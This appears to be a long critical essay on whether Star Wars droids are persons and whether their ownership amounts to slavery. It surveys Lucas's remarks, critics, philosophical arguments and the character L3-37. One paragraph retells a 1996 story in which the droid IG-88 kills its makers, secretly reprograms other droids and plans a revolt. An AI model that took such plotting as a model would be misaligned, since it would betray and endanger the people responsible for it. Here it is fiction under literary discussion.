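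In the 1977 film, C-3PO remembers neither Owen's farm, where he had lived, nor Anakin, whom he had known as his maker. Gibbons and colleagues treat this as an inconsistency in the story, but Organa's order to wipe C-3PO's memory accounts for it. A single straight line of explanation would have been enough, but Lucas made the order the last gag in the droids' long double act. Organa orders the wipe along with kind treatment and a cleaning. C-3PO understands at once what he is about to lose, and R2-D2, who will keep his own memories, laughs.

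### Lucas's answer

Lucas has said that droids are not fully people, both in "The Characters of Star Wars", a featurette on the 2004 DVD release of the original trilogy, and in an interview with Gavin Edwards that *Rolling Stone* published on June 2, 2005, two weeks after *Revenge of the Sith* opened. According to Wookieepedia, which paraphrases the two statements together, he granted that droids like R2-D2 and C-3PO are very human in nature but said they are only programmed to act like human beings and have no soul.

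Much in the films supports Lucas. A protocol droid's job is to put people at ease, so its maker would give it manners and an anxious voice whether or not it felt anything. C-3PO credits his grasp of human behavior to programming. Qui-Gon tells Jar Jar Binks, a living being, "The ability to speak does not make you intelligent," and a skeptic could say the same about droids. When Anakin destroys the ship that controls the invading army at the end of *The Phantom Menace*, every battle droid on the planet below stops at the same instant. The droids also show little interest in freedom. Gibbons and colleagues contrast them with Pinocchio and with David, the robot boy of Steven Spielberg's *A.I.* (2001), because the droids do not try to escape their condition.

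If all this is right, R2-D2 is a superb appliance. Luke's fondness for him would reflect well on Luke, as caring for an old tractor would, but Luke would owe him nothing. Organa would only have deleted files when he had C-3PO's memory wiped. And since there would be nobody there to enslave, owning droids would not be slavery.

The clone soldiers complicate this view. In *Attack of the Clones*, the Republic acquires an army of men grown to order. Their makers boast that the clones can think creatively and are far superior to droids, but also that they have altered the clones' genes to make them less independent and perfectly obedient. RetroZap's *Do Clones Dream of Electric Banthas?* judges them the hardest group in the galaxy to classify, while the official Lucasfilm site's *20 Star Wars* quotations feature calls them people with emotions, "not mindless automatons". If a being that was designed,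 sold and made obedient may still be a person, then programming alone can't disqualify a droid.

Jeanne Cavelos had already argued for droid emotions from behavior in *R2-D2 and C-3PO*, an extract from her 1999 book *The Science of Star Wars*. She drew on the neurologist Antonio Damasio's patients with damage to the frontal part of the brain. One drove calmly over ice because he felt no panic when the car ahead skidded. But when he was offered two dates for his next appointment, he weighed them for nearly half an hour, until Damasio chose for him. Without feelings, he couldn't sense that the choice didn't matter, so he kept deliberating. R2-D2 and C-3PO set priorities, stay motivated and make decisions, so Cavelos inferred that they probably have emotions. Her argument shows that a capable robot might need something that functions like emotion, but it leaves open whether the robot would feel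 pain, which is the question that matters for slavery.

Lucas invented these characters and is the best authority on them where the films leave questions open, but he has not been consistent. In a 1977 documentary quoted by Pop Culture Detective, he said he had wanted to take two robots and "make them into human beings, and make them the most interesting characters." In 2024 he explained the cantina's ban on droids as a point about prejudice, which makes little sense if droids are only appliances. Wookieepedia reports that a book sold with the *Solo* Blu-ray credits him with the idea of droid rights.

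Lucas's interviews are also not part of the canon, so his comments in a featurette can't easily override the scene in the 1977 film where R2-D2 whimpers in the Jawas' hold with no human there to perform for. His claim that droids have no souls is easier to defend, since a being might feel fear and still have nothing in it that survives death.

### The Force

The films' nearest thing to a soul is the Force, the mystical power that Jedi draw on. In the 1977 film, Obi-Wan explains that all living things create it and that it binds the galaxy together. *The Phantom Menace* added that microscopic creatures called midi-chlorians live inside cells and connect their hosts to the Force. Qui-Gon measures Anakin's promise by testing his blood, which droids don't have. A few Jedi return after death as glowing figures, but no droid in the films does.

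Midi-chlorians mark a real difference between droids and organics, but they are a poor guide to who may be owned. Trees are alive and presumably have a share of the Force, yet nobody in Star Wars objects to owning them. Anakin has an extraordinary midi-chlorian count and his mother shows no special gift, but her slavery is as wrong as his. Padmé is shocked to learn that Anakin is a slave before anyone has tested his blood.

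The boundary is also less clear than the biology suggests. In *The Empire Strikes Back*, the Jedi master Yoda tells Luke to feel the Force between himself, a tree and a rock, and even between the land and a sunken ship. In a stage direction in the *Phantom Menace* screenplay, Qui-Gon senses destroyer droids before he can see them, though he may simply have heard them. Gibbons and colleagues think the Force may be part of the problem, because it lets the Jedi treat droids as lifeless while relying on them. They add that Obi-Wan's joke in the diner is ungrateful to R2-D2, who has repeatedly risked himself for the Jedi.

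### Do minds grow between wipes?

Some viewers have tried to reconcile Lucas's view with the droids' behavior, most simply by saying that droids have minds to different degrees. A battle droid run from a distant ship may have almost no mind of its own, while R2-D2 has a rich one. Pop Culture Detective describes such a spectrum but attributes the differences to writers who want lovable characters in one scene and disposable objects in the next. The films show droids of very different abilities, but they never establish a point below which a droid feels nothing. Battle droids who panic would be above any such point, so it would not excuse the jokes about them.

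In June 2013 a reader calling himself Sabriel extended the idea that unwiped droids develop a character, arguing in a comment on Slashdot's *The Plight of Star Wars Droids* that they can also become sentient. He wrote that hardware limits how far they develop, so the little droids that scurry round starship corridors never get much beyond the level of mice, while an R2 or C-3PO type can approach a human. In his account, most owners wipe their droids regularly because they want "compliant tools, not resentful slaves", so most people never meet a droid with a mind. He concluded that erasing R2-D2 or C-3PO would be like erasing a human.

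Sabriel presented all this as canon, but no film states it. Pop Culture Detective reaches much the same conclusion from hints in the films and television series, and infers that owners wipe droids' memories to keep sentience from emerging. Some of the hints are good. R2-D2, whose memory Anakin refuses to wipe, is the most willful droid in the prequels. *The Clone Wars* also has Huyang, a droid with a dry, authoritative manner who has taught Jedi children to build lightsabers for centuries.

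C-3PO is a difficult case because his temperament seems to come from his construction rather than his experience. When Anakin switches him on for Padmé, he is unfinished and has seen little beyond a boy's bedroom, yet within a minute he is mortified to learn that his parts are showing. After Organa has his memory wiped, he is the same fretful, loyal, snobbish character in the 1977 film. The nineteen years between the two events gave him time to develop a new personality, but it would be remarkable for him to develop the old one again. The wipe removes his memories of his maker, the farm, and Padmé.

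Even if the theory is true, it excuses only some owners. Someone who wipes a droid every week might never own a person, because the droid has no time to develop into one. This is the best defense of memory wiping anyone has offered, but it doesn't excuse Organa, who orders the erasure of more than a decade of a droid's memories.

Legends material discusses droid minds more openly than the films do. In Wallace's 2006 guide, the galaxy's philosophers have argued over droid sentience since the founding of the Republic. Plaristes argues against it in his treatise *Of Minds and Machines*, while others hold that droids are self-aware and that many feel emotion and pain. Some droids are religious. They belong to the faith of a people called the Sunesi or worship in crowds among the rust heaps of Ronyards, and some appear to believe in an afterlife. The guide came out a year after Lucas's *Rolling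 Stone* interview and left the question of droid sentience open.

Legends authors also wrote about droids who claim a freedom that droids never get in the prequels. Michael Reaves's novel *Darth Maul: Shadow Hunter* (2001) features I-5YQ, a sardonic protocol droid whose human companion treats him as a business partner. In Kevin J. Anderson's story "Therefore I Am", from the 1996 anthology *Tales of the Bounty Hunters*, the assassin droid IG-88 becomes conscious as soon as his makers switch him on, and kills them. He seizes the factory planet Mechis III and plants secret orders in the droids it ships, so that they will rise on his signal. To send the signal, he loads his mind into the computer of the Empire's second Death Star, where he also plays tricks with the Emperor's doors. The rebels blow up the station, as they do in *Return of the Jedi*, just before he gives the signal, and they never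 learn that they have stopped a droid revolution.

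## Critics call it slavery, 2005 to 2017

While Legends authors were inventing droids who rebelled, a few viewers had begun to call the obedient ones slaves. The philosopher Robert Arp contributed a chapter called "'If Droids Could Think...': Droids as Slaves and Persons" to the 2005 anthology *Star Wars and Philosophy*. The quotation in the title is from Obi-Wan's joke in the diner. The subtitle connects slavery with personhood, as nearly every later critic would. If droids such as C-3PO are persons, the people who own them are slaveholders.

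The Canadian novelist Robert J. Sawyer reached a larger audience with a talk at the University of Waterloo on October 2, 2007, listed on his website as *"A Galaxy Far, Far Away" My Ass!* (2008). The broadcaster TVOntario recorded it for a lecture series, the audio circulated online, and in June 2008 a fan, Evan Steacy, turned it into three illustrated videos. Sawyer mainly discussed the social criticism that science fiction used to offer, which he thought the success of Star Wars had blunted, according to Futurismic's *Robert J. Sawyer on SF and Hollywood* (2008). TheoFantastique's *Robert J. Sawyer, "A long time ago," and science fiction's social commentary* explains that he saw the opening words, "A long time ago in a galaxy far, far away", as Lucas's disclaimer that the story had nothing to do with real life.

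Sawyer thought the story had plenty to do with real life, and he cited the droids as part of his evidence. He called the language of the cantina scene racist. TheoFantastique's *STAR WARS Droid Treatment* suggests that the scene may instead reflect people's mixed feelings about robots. The bartender's tone supports Sawyer's reading. A poster in the forum poll *Would you say that STAR WARS droids are persons?* observed that the bartender doesn't sound like someone asking customers to leave their bicycles outside.

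Sawyer also said that buying and selling droids was slavery and made the heroes morally reprehensible. Users of the website MetaFilter discussed the videos in *A Longer Time Ago, Two Galaxies Crossed Paths* (2011). One of them, valkyryn, objected that Sawyer "makes absolutely no argument for his key proposition", and argued that he had skipped a good case that droids aren't people. Another user, acheekymonkey, answered that the sale is uncomfortable to watch even if droids aren't people, because the film presents them as people and viewers have to suppress that to accept the sale. A third guessed that Sawyer was practicing contrarian positions because he wanted to write for the online magazine *Slate*. About eighteen months later, *Slate* published another writer's version of the argument.

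Amateur critics were making the same complaint by then. Garland (2011), in *Star Wars' Slippery Slope*, pointed out that viewers see Jabba's slaves, conclude that he is a bad person and enjoy his comeuppance, but overlook the droids. An essay on the political site Daily Kos in January 2012 added that everyone in the films, including the droids themselves, regards droids as effectively slaves.

The *Slate* article, by the journalist Erik Sofge, appeared in June 2013. "George Lucas doesn't care about metal people," Sofge wrote, adapting the rapper Kanye West's remark about President George W. Bush and Black people. He found it strange that robots are treated so harshly in a galaxy with as many friendly aliens as villainous ones. They cower before the heroes and scream while torturers brand them. His best observation is that C-3PO has reason to be a coward, since people in these films do deactivate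 droids, sometimes only because they talk too much. Sofge concluded that C-3PO "knows the score" when he begs Luke not to deactivate him, though the line passes as a comic servant's panic. Sofge called his argument "relatively troll-free" in a summary that Soulskill posted on Slashdot.

A month later, Emmet Asher-Perrin's Tor.com column *Feral Ewoks and Other Disturbing Things* (2013) put droids first in a list of horrors that Star Wars passes over. Sofge had written mostly about fear, but Asher-Perrin focused on what owners do to a droid's character, comparing regular memory wipes to giving a human a concussion each time a personality began to emerge. Asher-Perrin also asked why a droid would run away without a restraining bolt, and suggested that it probably disliked the work or would prefer not to have an owner. Neither reason seemed to matter to anyone in the films.

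### December 2015

*The Force Awakens*, the first live-action Star Wars film in ten years, opened in the United States on December 18, 2015, and prompted a burst of articles about droids. ScreenAnarchy's *Destroy All Monsters* (2015) took its subtitle, "Our Lot In Life", from C-3PO's complaint in the desert. GeekDad, a website for parents, argued that if droids are sentient, nearly every living creature in the films practices or condones evil. It said the rebels might be worse than the Empire because they seat astromechs on the outside of their fighters, exposed to enemy fire. One reader accused the site of hastily writing an article before the film came out.

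The fullest criticism came from Jonathan Last, a writer at the conservative *Weekly Standard*, in the Washington Free Beacon's *Are Droids Slaves?*. The Washington Examiner, which reprinted the essay, dates it to the day of the film's release. Last had always hated the Jawas without knowing why, and decided thirty years later that it was because they were slave traders. He used "robots" for simple machines, such as the little black ones that scoot around the Death Star, and "droids" for those like C-3PO and R2-D2. He argued that droids show devotion, fear deactivation as people fear death, and even have a religion, since C-3PO exclaims "Thank the Maker!" in his oil bath.

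Last then compared their treatment with slavery in America. R2-D2's capture reminded him of the scene in *Roots*, the television drama about an enslaved family, in which slavers seize Kunta Kinte. He likened the Jawas' dark, crowded hold to a ship on the Middle Passage, the crossing from Africa to the Americas. Owen inspects the line of droids, points out their flaws and haggles, as a buyer would at a slave market. The cantina turns the droids away. Last compared EV-9D9, the droid who torments other droids for Jabba, to Stephen, the enslaved butler who helps his owner oppress other slaves in the 2012 film *Django Unchained*.

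The comparison with American slavery works best for the sale, where the buyers and sellers do nearly the same things. It leaves out much that defined American slavery, such as race and the sale of children away from their parents. *Robot Rights?* (2020), a paper on real machines, argues that listing enslaved people alongside robots dehumanizes the people. Slavery is wrong, on this argument, because it treats humans as instruments, which is what robots are. This is a reason not to use the parallel carelessly, but C-3PO is a fictional character who grieves and pleads, so he is a poor example of a mere instrument.

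Last was being mischievous when he went on to prefer the Empire. He had already argued elsewhere that the Empire was the force for good, and in this essay he called the destruction of Leia's home planet, Alderaan, "not only justified, but prudent". He argued that the Empire was more enlightened about droids because it uses few of them, its fighters carry no astromechs, and Darth Vader offers work to two droid bounty hunters, IG-88 and 4-LOM, on the same terms as their living rivals. The rebels, meanwhile, depend on unpaid droids everywhere.

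He gets this result by applying different standards to the Empire and its opponents. He calls the machine that hovers over Leia in her cell a mere "robot", without giving a reason, but counts the rebels' medical machines as enslaved droids. He blames the Republic and the Jedi for Anakin's slavery on Tatooine, where the Republic has no power. He says that the films show actual slavery only in the Republic's time, although Jabba chains up Leia and Oola on Tatooine under the Empire. He ends the essay by wishing that stormtroopers had thrown the Jawas into a monster's mouth instead of merely killing them. None of this affects his case about droids, which would be just as strong if the Empire owned huge numbers of them.

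In the Townhall column *'Star Wars' and Slavery* (2016), Last's friend Jonah Goldberg described him as a leading source of "ridiculous" revisionism about the films but found the argument about droids "nearly incontrovertible". The economist Paul Krugman reached a similar view after seeing the new film, in a blog post quoted in the Mad Sociologist Blog's *On the Star Wars Universe, Slavery and R2D2 the Mastermind!*. Krugman wrote that droids have emotions and form friendships, so they "are, in effect, people", yet even the good guys treat them as "indentured servants at best". He noticed that characters call the heroic pilot Poe Dameron the "master" of his droid, BB-8. Indentured servants sign a contract and go free when it ends, but no one offers BB-8 those terms, and the sociologist who quoted Krugman said plainly that droids were slaves.

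### The argument in three premises

These critics differ in tone and in whom they blame, but they share an argument:

1. Droid characters such as C-3PO and R2-D2 have feelings and make choices.
2. Organics own these droids, sell them and restrain them.
3. Owning a being that has feelings and makes choices is slavery.

If all three premises are true, Luke is a slaveholder. The second, that droids are property, is the easiest to establish because the characters say so themselves. A GeekDad reader suggested that droids might be property only on backward planets like Tatooine, and that C-3PO and R2-D2 had chosen to join the rebellion. They may well have believed in it, but Luke was a leading rebel when he gave both of them to Jabba, and Krugman found that Poe's comrades still used the word "master" a generation later. A few droids, such as the bounty hunters Last mentions, work for themselves,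 so the premise is true of most droids but not all.

### Do droids feel and choose?

Most of the dispute has been about the first premise, and Last's evidence for it is uneven. He wrote that C-3PO would pass the Turing test, meaning that someone talking with him could not tell him from a human. That would show that C-3PO is good at conversation, which is his job, but he might still feel nothing. Last also took R2-D2's "devotion" to imply free will, but people call dogs devoted without settling whether dogs have free will. The evidence from religion is weaker still. Speculative Faith's *Pretense or Reality*, a reply to Last on a site for Christian readers of fantasy, points out that the droids' maker is man. In the prequels, C-3PO calls Anakin "the maker".

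C-3PO's fear is better evidence that droids have feelings, and Jabba's dungeon is stronger still. Last argued that EV-9D9 would have no need to teach R2-D2 respect if somebody could simply program him to show it. A reader of GeekDad asked whether Jabba really keeps a room in which one set of unfeeling droids acts out the torture of another. Someone replied that he owned a Halloween record full of screams, and the record wasn't sentient. That is a fair answer to anyone who thinks a scream proves pain, but it doesn't explain why Jabba's household would stage such a scene. People play a Halloween record to frighten listeners who can feel fear, and the audience in the dungeon consists of droids.

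A Speculative Faith writer preferred to think of droids as machines carrying out their inventors' purposes, because if human sentience is a divine spark, humans can't build it into a machine. Readers who share that belief have a reason to reject the first premise however C-3PO behaves. GeekDad argued instead that people can judge one another's minds only by behavior, and that droids behave as if they were sentient. Margaret L. Carter, a fantasy writer, agreed in *Cybernetic Slavery in the New Republic* (2016). This argument is somewhat incomplete, because people also know that other humans have brains like their own, which they can't say of an astromech.

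Dan Burkett took on John Searle's Chinese Room, the best-known philosophical argument against thinking machines, in a chapter of *The Ultimate Star Wars and Philosophy* (2015). Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rulebook. People pass him questions in Chinese, he uses the book to match the symbols to others, and he passes back answers that look fluent. The man understands none of it, so Searle concluded that a computer could also give all the right answers by following rules without understanding them. Burkett renamed the thought experiment the Bocce Room, after the language Owen asks C-3PO about before buying him.

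According to a review by Ceravolo, Cinti and Mortini (2016), Burkett tried to turn the Chinese Room argument against Searle by stressing how similarly humans and machines learn a language and use it with others. He concluded that droids are at least capable of human behavior and that people shouldn't treat them as second-class beings. Searle could accept the point about behavior, since the man in the room also gives perfect replies without understanding Chinese. Burkett's reversal still makes it awkward to say, on the same evidence, that Owen understands and C-3PO doesn't. But the charge of slavery depends less on whether C-3PO understands Bocce than on whether he minds what happens to him, which has little to do with the Chinese Room.

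In *Knights of the Old Republic EP20*, a post about a Star Wars game, the game critic Shamus Young (Shamus, 2015) wrote that the series plainly doesn't present droids as an oppressed class or ask anyone to worry about their freedom. He gave Lucas the benefit of the doubt on slavery and so had always assumed that droids had no real feelings, though he admitted that this assumption was his own invention. Like Last, Young noticed that the heroes are supposed to be good while the droids seem to suffer. His assumption keeps the heroes good, but it also makes C-3PO's offer of his own parts to repair R2-D2 only a machine's routine, which spoils one of the warmest moments in the 1977 film.

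A Speculative Faith reader suggested answering the slavery charge by saying that droids are characters and their sentience is an illusion "like all other characters'". That is true, but it applies equally to Luke. Anyone who accepts during a film that Luke longs to leave the farm can also accept that C-3PO is afraid.

### What a restraining bolt proves

Last reasoned that if droids had no wills of their own, nobody would need a restraining bolt to stop them from leaving, so the bolt suggests that they have free will and their own "ideas, hopes, and dreams".

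People restrain many things that have no hopes or dreams, putting brakes on carts and alarms on cars. In *The Plight of Droids*, a role-playing forum thread that shaddai began about Sofge's article, one player wrote that most people in the galaxy would see a restraining bolt as something like a car alarm, and a memory wipe as something like reformatting a computer after a virus. The player added that owners would want such protection because nobody likes the thought of household appliances wandering off.

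Unlike a car alarm, however, the bolt works against the droid rather than a thief, which suggests that the droid might leave on its own. Speculative Faith's explanation was that stolen droids may tend to return to their original owners because of their programming. Last's critics usually get too little credit for how well this fits the films. The Jawas deal in stray and stolen droids, so they would need bolts. Jabba has just received C-3PO from Luke and might expect him to go back. When R2-D2 gets his own bolt off, he leaves at once to finish a job for an earlier master, rather than to seek freedom.

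R2-D2's ruse for getting Luke to remove the restraining bolt is harder to compare to a homing pigeon returning to its loft. To trick Luke, he must have some idea of what Luke believes and how to change it. Even so, he could be using that intelligence to pursue a goal that somebody gave him.

The restraining bolt supports a smaller conclusion than Last drew. It shows that droids can have aims that conflict with their owners' orders, and that owners know it, but not that droids feel anything or want to be free. Asher-Perrin gives two reasons for running away, dislike of the work and dislike of being property, but omits R2-D2's reason, which is loyalty to someone else.

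### Built to serve

The third premise received the least attention, but it is too broad as stated, because cows have feelings and make choices, farmers own them, and few people call that slavery. One reader of GeekDad concluded that the films' characters "treat droids as we treat animals". James Okapal's chapter *Of Battle Droids and Zillo Beasts* (2015), in the same anthology as Burkett's, uses Star Wars to distinguish whether a being counts morally from how much it counts. A droid that feels pain would count for something, and torturing it would be wrong. To show that owning it is slavery, critics need to show that it is a person.

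*Do Androids Dream?*, a paper by the legal scholar Hubbard (2011), had already argued that the law should treat an artifact as a person if it asks to be treated as one and has three capacities. It must be able to deal with its surroundings and think and communicate in complex ways; have a sense of itself and care about carrying out its own plan for its life; and be able to live in a community with other persons, at least out of mutual self-interest. C-3PO easily meets the first and third requirements, but the second is harder because his plan for his life seems to consist of avoiding danger and being useful to somebody. A skeptical reader of GeekDad made a similar point: "Show me a power droid that decided it wanted to be a protocol droid." R2-D2 does better on the second requirement because he keeps setting himself tasks that nobody ordered, but neither droid asks for legal personhood, as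 Hubbard's test requires.

The most serious reply to the critics is that droids may want to serve. Slavery takes a human slave's own life away from him, but droids' makers build them to serve, and C-3PO appears to want the role he was built for. He is miserable when he thinks Luke has rejected him and content when he is working among people he likes. If Luke freed him, he would very likely stay and go on translating. Goldberg compared such willing servants to the shmoos in the comic strip *Li'l Abner*, creatures so eager to please that they roast themselves when a hungry person looks at them. He decided that droids aren't shmoos, because the Jawas have to restrain them and they fear deactivation. But he ended less certain than he began, allowing that there might be nothing wrong with programming a sentient computer to be loyal forever.

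Droids' contentment is weaker evidence because their owners have so much control over it. Owners can erase a droid that becomes difficult, so the remaining droids will tend to be agreeable. Endrik Tenebris, a forum player in shaddai's thread, argued that if selling droids is acceptable because they aren't sentient, and they aren't sentient because their owners fit them with inhibitors and wipe their memories, then the inhibitors and wipes need defending. Another player defended them as safety features. That is reasonable for a machine that might run amok, but Owen orders R2-D2's memory wiped because the droid remembers a previous owner.

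Carter's first reaction was that droids and human slaves were not the same, because human masters did not make their slaves. Last never addressed this difference directly. It has some force, since slavers tore Kunta Kinte from a home and a family, while a droid fresh from the factory has lost nothing. But it helps the maker more than the buyer, and Owen and Luke built neither of their droids. It also fails for people born into slavery, whom nobody captured and whose owners sometimes arranged their births. Being responsible for someone's existence did not entitle anyone to own them. Carter came to agree with Last that robots who act self-aware are people and that nobody should enslave them.

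The Mad Sociologist Blog drew a warning from American slavery, whose defenders first justified it on the ground that Africans were not Christians and, when that became inconvenient, said that Africans were not quite human. The shift shows how readily owners find a reason why the people they own don't count, but it doesn't prove that such a reason is false for droids, who really do differ from humans.

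### Does kindness answer the charge?

Sofge accused Lucas of not caring, and the best answer is Patell's view that the films judge characters by how they treat droids. He calls the droids an "ethical index" and traces the pattern through all nine main films, including BB-8 and D-O in the sequels. Patell also sees the droids as an example of what he calls the power of the margins. The Empire loses the Death Star because an officer overlooks R2-D2 and C-3PO in their escape pod. Tithed_Verse made a similar argument on the forum Sufficient Velocity in *depersonalization of droids and the dark side of the force*, saying that the series was already exploring slavery and evil through its droids before it showed any living slaves.

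If Patell is right, viewers who feel uneasy when Jabba's servants brand a droid are responding as Lucas intended. But the treatment of droids is sometimes an odd index of character. Leia switches C-3PO off mid-sentence and Organa has his memory erased, yet they are among the most admirable people in the films.

More importantly, kind treatment doesn't answer the critics' objection, which is to ownership itself. Last granted that "perhaps even most" masters are good ones, like Luke. But a kind owner can still give a droid away, as Luke does, and the droid has no say in whether the next owner is kind. Asher-Perrin observed that R2-D2 and C-3PO become part of the heroes' family, and thought this made things worse, because the heroes know from living with droids what they are like and still never seem to wonder about other people's droids.

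Slaves have sometimes enjoyed affection and high standing. Goldberg thought droid servitude would have looked familiar in ancient Rome, which celebrated the loyalty of slaves, or in the Ottoman Empire, which used them to run its civil service and fight its wars. He cited Sokollu Mehmed Pasha, whom he described as a slave and the empire's real ruler for 15 years. R2-D2, who is trusted with military secrets and praised by a queen, is more like him than like a field hand. A player in shaddai's thread imagined future generations saying "Luke Skywalker owned droids!" as people now say that George Washington owned slaves. Like Patell's index, this comparison is compatible with Luke having virtues, but those virtues don't settle the question of slavery. In the films released up to 2017, no hero offers a droid its freedom.

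The director David Fincher once pitched Kathleen Kennedy, then the president of Lucasfilm, a film that would have followed the whole Skywalker story through C-3PO and R2-D2. He recalled the pitch at the end of November 2026 in an interview on the podcast *Happy Sad Confused*, retold by Jennings (2026) in *David Fincher Might Be On To Something With His Star Wars Pitch*. The droids, he said, were "essentially slaves who would bear witness to the folly of man". Jennings writes that Lucas's sale of the company to Disney ended the idea. Fincher used the critics' word without their indignation. He thought that the droids' capture, their sale and their place at the edge of events were crucial to the 1977 film, and that the series had since lost these elements. The droids' servitude also explains why they are present for so much of the Skywalkers' history, since a Skywalker, or someone close to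 one, nearly always owns them.

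## Solo, 2018: how L3-37 was made and what she does on screen

In *Solo: A Star Wars Story* (2018), L3-37 asks for freedom almost every time she appears. Droids in the films released up to 2017 complain, run away and grieve, but none asks to be free. L3-37 is the co-pilot of Lando Calrissian, the gambler who owns the starship *Millennium Falcon* before Han Solo wins it from him at cards. Phoebe Waller-Bridge, the English writer and star of the television comedy *Fleabag*, plays her.

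L3-37 built herself. Lucasfilm's databank entry *L3-37* describes her as a mix of astromech and protocol droid parts. The film's expanded novelization, quoted in Wookieepedia's *L3-37*, explains how she did it. Her first owner cleaned her sensors, forgot to put her restraining bolt back on and went to bed, leaving her alone in a workshop full of spare parts. She gave herself a two-legged body, enlarged her memory and downloaded every known droid freedom case from any government's courts.

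L3-37 started as one kind of machine and chose to become another, so the GeekDad reader who wanted to see a power droid decide to be a protocol droid would have to take her seriously. Hubbard's test for legal personhood requires a machine to ask for it, which L3-37 does and R2-D2 and C-3PO never do.

### From the cantina to a comic revolutionary

Comedy directors Phil Lord and Christopher Miller began the film, and Ron Howard replaced them midway through production. Lawrence Kasdan, co-writer of two films in the original trilogy, wrote the script with his son Jonathan. When the film came out for home viewing, Jonathan Kasdan posted 52 notes about it on Twitter, which SlashFilm's *'Solo' Facts Revealed By Co-Writer Jonathan Kasdan* reproduces. He wrote that L3-37 came out of conversations he and his father had with Lord and Miller. She grew from Miller's remark that it was funny for the cantina's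 bartender to object to C-3PO, since droids seem to be "the least rambunctious folk in the galaxy."

TheWrap's *'Solo' Writer Reveals Four Scenes Conceived by Phil Lord & Chris Miller* lists L3-37 among the pair's ideas that survived the change of directors, and describes Miller as noticing the bartender's prejudice against droids. Kasdan himself puts it more lightly, saying Miller was amused that anyone would bother to keep C-3PO out of a bar, when C-3PO would never start a fight in one. L3-37 does start a bar fight in her first scene.

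Waller-Bridge had never seen a Star Wars film. She had to look up the word "droid" when she saw it in a stage direction, according to Looper's *Secrets Of L3-37 In Solo*. She recalled in The Positive Mom's *This Is The Droid You're Looking For! Interview With Phoebe Waller-Bridge* that her audition with Lord and Miller, who knew her comedy, was about an hour of improvising and talking about the character. Whenever she tried something more robotic, the filmmakers told her to stop and be natural.

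She has given two reasons for that advice. In the Positive Mom interview, she explained that L3-37 had built herself to be relaxed in her voice and body. In a *Vanity Fair* interview quoted in Bleeding Cool's *Solo*, she remembered people on the set telling her it was "way funnier and sillier" when she didn't act like a machine. Both can be true, because L3-37's humanlike manner makes her demand for rights more plausible and also gets laughs, coming from a machine with a saucer-shaped head.

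Waller-Bridge seems to have liked the character's politics. She told The Positive Mom that L3-37 believes people treat droids as "second class citizens", and described her as "like a social justice warrior". She meant this as praise, though people often use the phrase to mock activists. In an interview excerpted in SlashFilm's *How Phoebe Waller-Bridge's 'Solo' Droid Is Unlike Any Robot In 'Star Wars'*, Jonathan Kasdan called L3-37 an engine "not just for comedy, but for point of view".

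The designers first tried L3-37 as a squat droid, closer in size to R2-D2. They later made her tall but kept the idea that she had started out small and added her own limbs. "She's given herself a voice," the costume designer Glyn Dillon said in remarks quoted by Looper. She can argue her own case, while R2-D2 needs C-3PO to translate his beeps, and C-3PO often adds an apology.

The writers also changed her relationship to Lando. According to Wookieepedia, in an early version of the story she came with the *Falcon* when he acquired it. Lando won the ship in a card game, so she would have been part of his winnings. By February 2018, *Entertainment Weekly* was describing her as a droid who belongs to no one, a description relayed in *Details On Lando's Droid L3-37 In Solo* (Dustin, 2018). The finished film is less clear about whether anyone owns her. Nobody calls Lando her master, but he talks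 as if he could have her memory wiped.

### Did Lucas invent droid rights?

The American retailer Target sold the Blu-ray with a collectible art book that gives Lucas some of the credit. It describes L3-37 as the first droid in Star Wars to embody "droid rights, activism, and autonomy," an idea it says he devised in the early 2000s. Kasdan's account can still be right, because Lucas could have had the general idea long before Miller's remark led to this character. But the book's claim is too broad if it means that nobody had thought of droid autonomy before Lucas. Kevin J. Anderson's IG-88 planned a droid revolution in a 1996 story, and Mari Wolf's droids quit work and joined a march in a 1952 one. Neither of the films Lucas released in the early 2000s has a droid activist.

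If the book is right, Lucas came up with droid rights within a few years of saying that droids have no souls and are only programmed to act like people. He may have seen droid rights as a cause that some characters would believe in, rightly or wrongly. He may also have thought that a being can have rights without a soul. His point about programming is harder to reconcile with droid rights. If programming explains everything a droid does, it also explains L3-37's demand for rights, and her speeches are no better evidence than C-3PO's good manners that droids are more than their programming.

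In *Last Shot*, a 2018 novel about Lando and Han, L3-37 explains how a droid can outgrow its programming. In a passage quoted on Wookieepedia, she grants that somebody in a factory put her together and somebody else programmed her. But she tells Lando that droids are programmed to learn, so they grow away from "that singular moment of creation" and may end up as their own makers. A human could say much the same about parents and schooling. Her argument counters the claim that whoever programmed a droid has settled what it will want, though it doesn't show that she feels anything.

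### The cage fight

Han, Chewbacca, Han's old girlfriend Qi'ra and a thief named Tobias Beckett have to steal coaxium, a valuable starship fuel, from the mines of Kessel. They need a fast ship, so they go to Lando, who is playing cards at a lodge on a snowy planet. Customers there watch droids fight in a cage.

L3-37 is outside the cage, trying to reason with one of the fighters. She rattles the bars and screams "We are sentient!", according to *L3-37 and the Droid Rights Charade* in the Los Angeles Review of Books. The whole legal dispute depends on whether droids are sentient, and she is shouting this at a crowd that has come to see them smash each other. When the man who runs the fights threatens to flip her switch, she says, "Good luck finding it." The line is a dirty joke, but it also has a serious point, because Leia once shut C-3PO up by switching him off. L3-37 then grabs the man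 by the face. Clint Howard, the director's brother, plays him, and Waller-Bridge recalled in Monsters and Critics that he kept asking her to hit him harder.

The fight promoter is the ridiculous one until Lando arrives and says, "L3! Let go of the mean man's face." He sounds like a father talking to a toddler, which makes her protest look like a tantrum. She lets go, grumbling that "They don't even serve our kind here", according to the fan transcript in MovieQuotesandMore's *Solo*. Her line is nearly the same as the cantina bartender's, but she is complaining about the rule, whereas C-3PO heartily agreed to wait outside.

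Lando and L3-37 bicker all the way to the ship, and the fighting droids stay behind in their cage. She is right about what the lodge is doing to them, and nobody argues with her, but her protest changes nothing.

### "I actually would have her memory wiped"

L3-37 is annoyed that Lando has agreed to the Kessel job without asking her. Han, who badly wants to fly the *Falcon*, offers to take her place. Lando says she is definitely going. "Why? Because you're my organic overlord?" she asks. "Because I'm your captain, how about that?" he answers. His reply is partly fair, since a human co-pilot would also take orders from a captain.

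But Lando then tells Han, out of L3-37's hearing, that he would have her memory wiped if she didn't have "the best damn navigational database in the galaxy." No captain could say that about a human co-pilot. The joke is that L3-37 is exasperating and Lando is stuck with her. He gives no sign that wiping her would be wrong, only that he would lose the maps. He then raises his voice so she can hear him say that she could use a fresh coat of paint. "Landonis, you do not want to press that button with me," she says, responding only to the insult because she hasn't heard the threat.

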